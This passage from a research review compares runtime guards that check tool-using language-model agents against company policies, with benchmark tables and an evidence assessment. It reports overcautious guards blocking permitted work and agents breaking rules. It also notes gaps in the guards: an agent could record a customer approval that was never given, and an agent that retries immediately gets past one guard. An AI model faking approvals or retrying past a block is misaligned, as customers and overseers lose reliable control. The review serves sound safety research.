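Here *T*ₜ is the tool the agent calls at step *t*, and *φ* is the condition that the passcode matched and the order belongs to that account. The formula means that a successful identity check for the right account must come before every refund.

With an open-weight language model, Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

1. The language model writes a tool name and its arguments, and ordinary code checks that each argument has the right type.
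2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record into logic.
3. Z3, a solver, determines whether the record and the rules can all be true together.
4. If they can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name and the language model writes a new call.
5. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C records an error, which becomes part of the next prompt.

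The solver treats later steps as unknown. A refund without an earlier identity check contradicts the rule regardless of what comes later, so the refund never runs. A missing receipt causes no contradiction until the agent tries to finish. Agent-C then marks the ending as an error, but can't make the language model send the receipt.

Agent-C can't rewind a hosted model in this way because commercial providers don't give customers the probability of every possible token. Instead, it discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

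The team tested five language models on tau-bench. Its "utility" score counts tasks that the agent completed within the rules, so it is a safe success rate:

| Language model | Retail, no guard | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
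| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Conformance, the share of conversations that followed the rules, was 100% with Agent-C for every model. Without it, the figures were:

| Language model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% |

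The perfect scores are expected because Agent-C enforces the same rules that the test measures. They also depend on the recorded facts. The agent records the customer's approval by calling a tool named "action_confirmed", so it could record an approval that the customer never gave. The refund assistant's "confirmed" flag has the same weakness.

The increase in safe success is more informative. It was 18 to 35 percentage points for the small models and 1.5 to 4.8 points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke fewer rules to begin with. Rewinding mid-call accounts for only a small part of the increase. When Qwen3-8B had to restart each rejected call from the prompt, its safe success in retail was 36.5%, compared with 42.1% with rewinding and 11.3% with no guard.

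Rejecting calls without rewinding can also work well. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B had a slightly higher safe success rate with AgentSpec, a rule-based guard, than with Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), although AgentSpec let some violations through.

### Suggesting the next step

A guard can also tell the agent what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate a company's manual into temporal rules and limits on tool arguments. The system then models the task as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines their results. Before any task runs, an algorithm labels the calls available at each point in the game. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and progressing if it advances something the agent still has to do.

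When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the rule the call would break and suggests a permitted call instead. It also keeps the agent from finishing until every required step is done, up to a fixed number of calls.

In one test, a user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight at all. MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy class. In another test, the language-model judge DynaGuard misread a rule and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

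Anand and colleagues measured how often all five runs of a task succeeded, a stricter test than a single success. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% and from 23% to 26%, respectively. The smaller gains are within the margin of error. The team also created the benchmark, MANTRA.

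The comparison with AgentSpec isolates the value of advice better, because the same automated process wrote the rules for both guards. With the small model Qwen3-8B, single-run success on airline tasks was 75% with MENTOR and 51% with AgentSpec. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, MENTOR did better in two domains and slightly worse in the other two. Llama 3.1-8B sometimes repeated blocked calls despite the advice. A second version of MENTOR, which directly raises the probability of useful calls, increased Llama's five-run success on one set of tasks from 21% to 38%.

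MENTOR does not apply to tasks that require talking to people, because its agent gets the whole request at the start. MENTOR could suggest an identity check to the refund assistant, but it could not manage the exchange in which the customer agrees to the refund.

### Why the results differ

Nobody has tested these three designs with the same language models and the same rules, so the exact effect of each difference is unknown. The accuracy of the check is a likely cause. Sah and colleagues relied on a small language model that was instructed to approve identity searches, while Agent-C checks each call against the recorded facts. Explaining each block is not enough by itself, because Sah and colleagues' verifier did that too.

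The studies also count violations differently. Sah and colleagues treat any invented identifier as a violation. Agent-C's published identity rule requires that the lookup succeeded and that the order belongs to the account found, but does not check where the agent got the customer's details. This may partly explain why even the unguarded Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 11.3% in retail, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B had no safe successes.

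MENTOR's advice seems most useful when a block would otherwise leave the agent stuck. If the agent can find another route on its own, a correct block may be enough.

### The cost with stronger language models

With stronger language models, the effect of a guard ranges from a large loss to a large gain. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, compared three guards on an agent that used GPT 5.4. Their airline tasks come from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Some require the agent to refuse a forbidden change, and others require it to make a permitted one. The table shows single-run success:

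| Guard | Forbidden change | Permitted change | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard: fixed code checks each call | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard: a language model checks each change and explains | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide: a language model guides the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

With ToolGuard, the agent succeeded in ten more runs that called for a refusal, but in 23 fewer that called for a permitted change. The drop could come from rules that are too strict or from the agent giving up after a block. The agent was more consistent with ToolGuard, succeeding in all four runs on 52% of tasks, compared with 46% without a guard.

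PolicyGuide tracks the conversation's position in a workflow graph and gives the agent the next required step before each reply. Its largest gain was on telecom support, where the order of steps matters most and success rose from 38.4% to 86.6%. PolicyGuide does not guarantee that the agent follows the workflow, because a language model judges whether each step is complete. It also blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again gets through. The benchmark can also count runs that broke a procedural rule as successes, so these rates do not strictly measure safe completion.

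*NOMOS* (2026) tests a guard closer to formal verification. It compiles written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before use. On airline tasks, the guard made success more repeatable, because a forbidden change there spoils the final database and blocking it gives the agent a chance to replan. Success on retail tasks fell slightly, which *NOMOS* attributes to agents taking steps in the wrong order, not to the guard. For example, the retail policy allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer update the address, with or without the guard.

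A test of the refund assistant would need to include both customers who deserve a refund and customers who don't. If the shop tested only the second group, a guard like ToolGuard would look excellent even if it also blocked refunds that customers deserved.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine main claims in their systematic review. Seven got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec.

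The reviewers note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, which used a narrow simulated setting and gave no confidence intervals for its main figures. They found no independent replication. Their summary, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), overstates the study's results, because safe success was no lower with the verifier in any of the four comparisons in the table above.

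The other two claims were rated "Moderate", but neither concerns whether a guarded agent can finish its task. Even these ratings may be too high, because the reviewers started each claim at "High", whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing method combines five qualities: soundness (it never approves a violation), completeness (it covers the whole plan), scalability, rules that match what people intended, and an agent that remains useful. Their main search ended in May 2026, before *MENTOR*, *PolicyGuide* and *NOMOS* appeared, but the first two do not change the conclusion. *MENTOR* depends on an automatic translation of the manual that may be wrong, and *PolicyGuide* gives up the guarantee that a forbidden step never runs.
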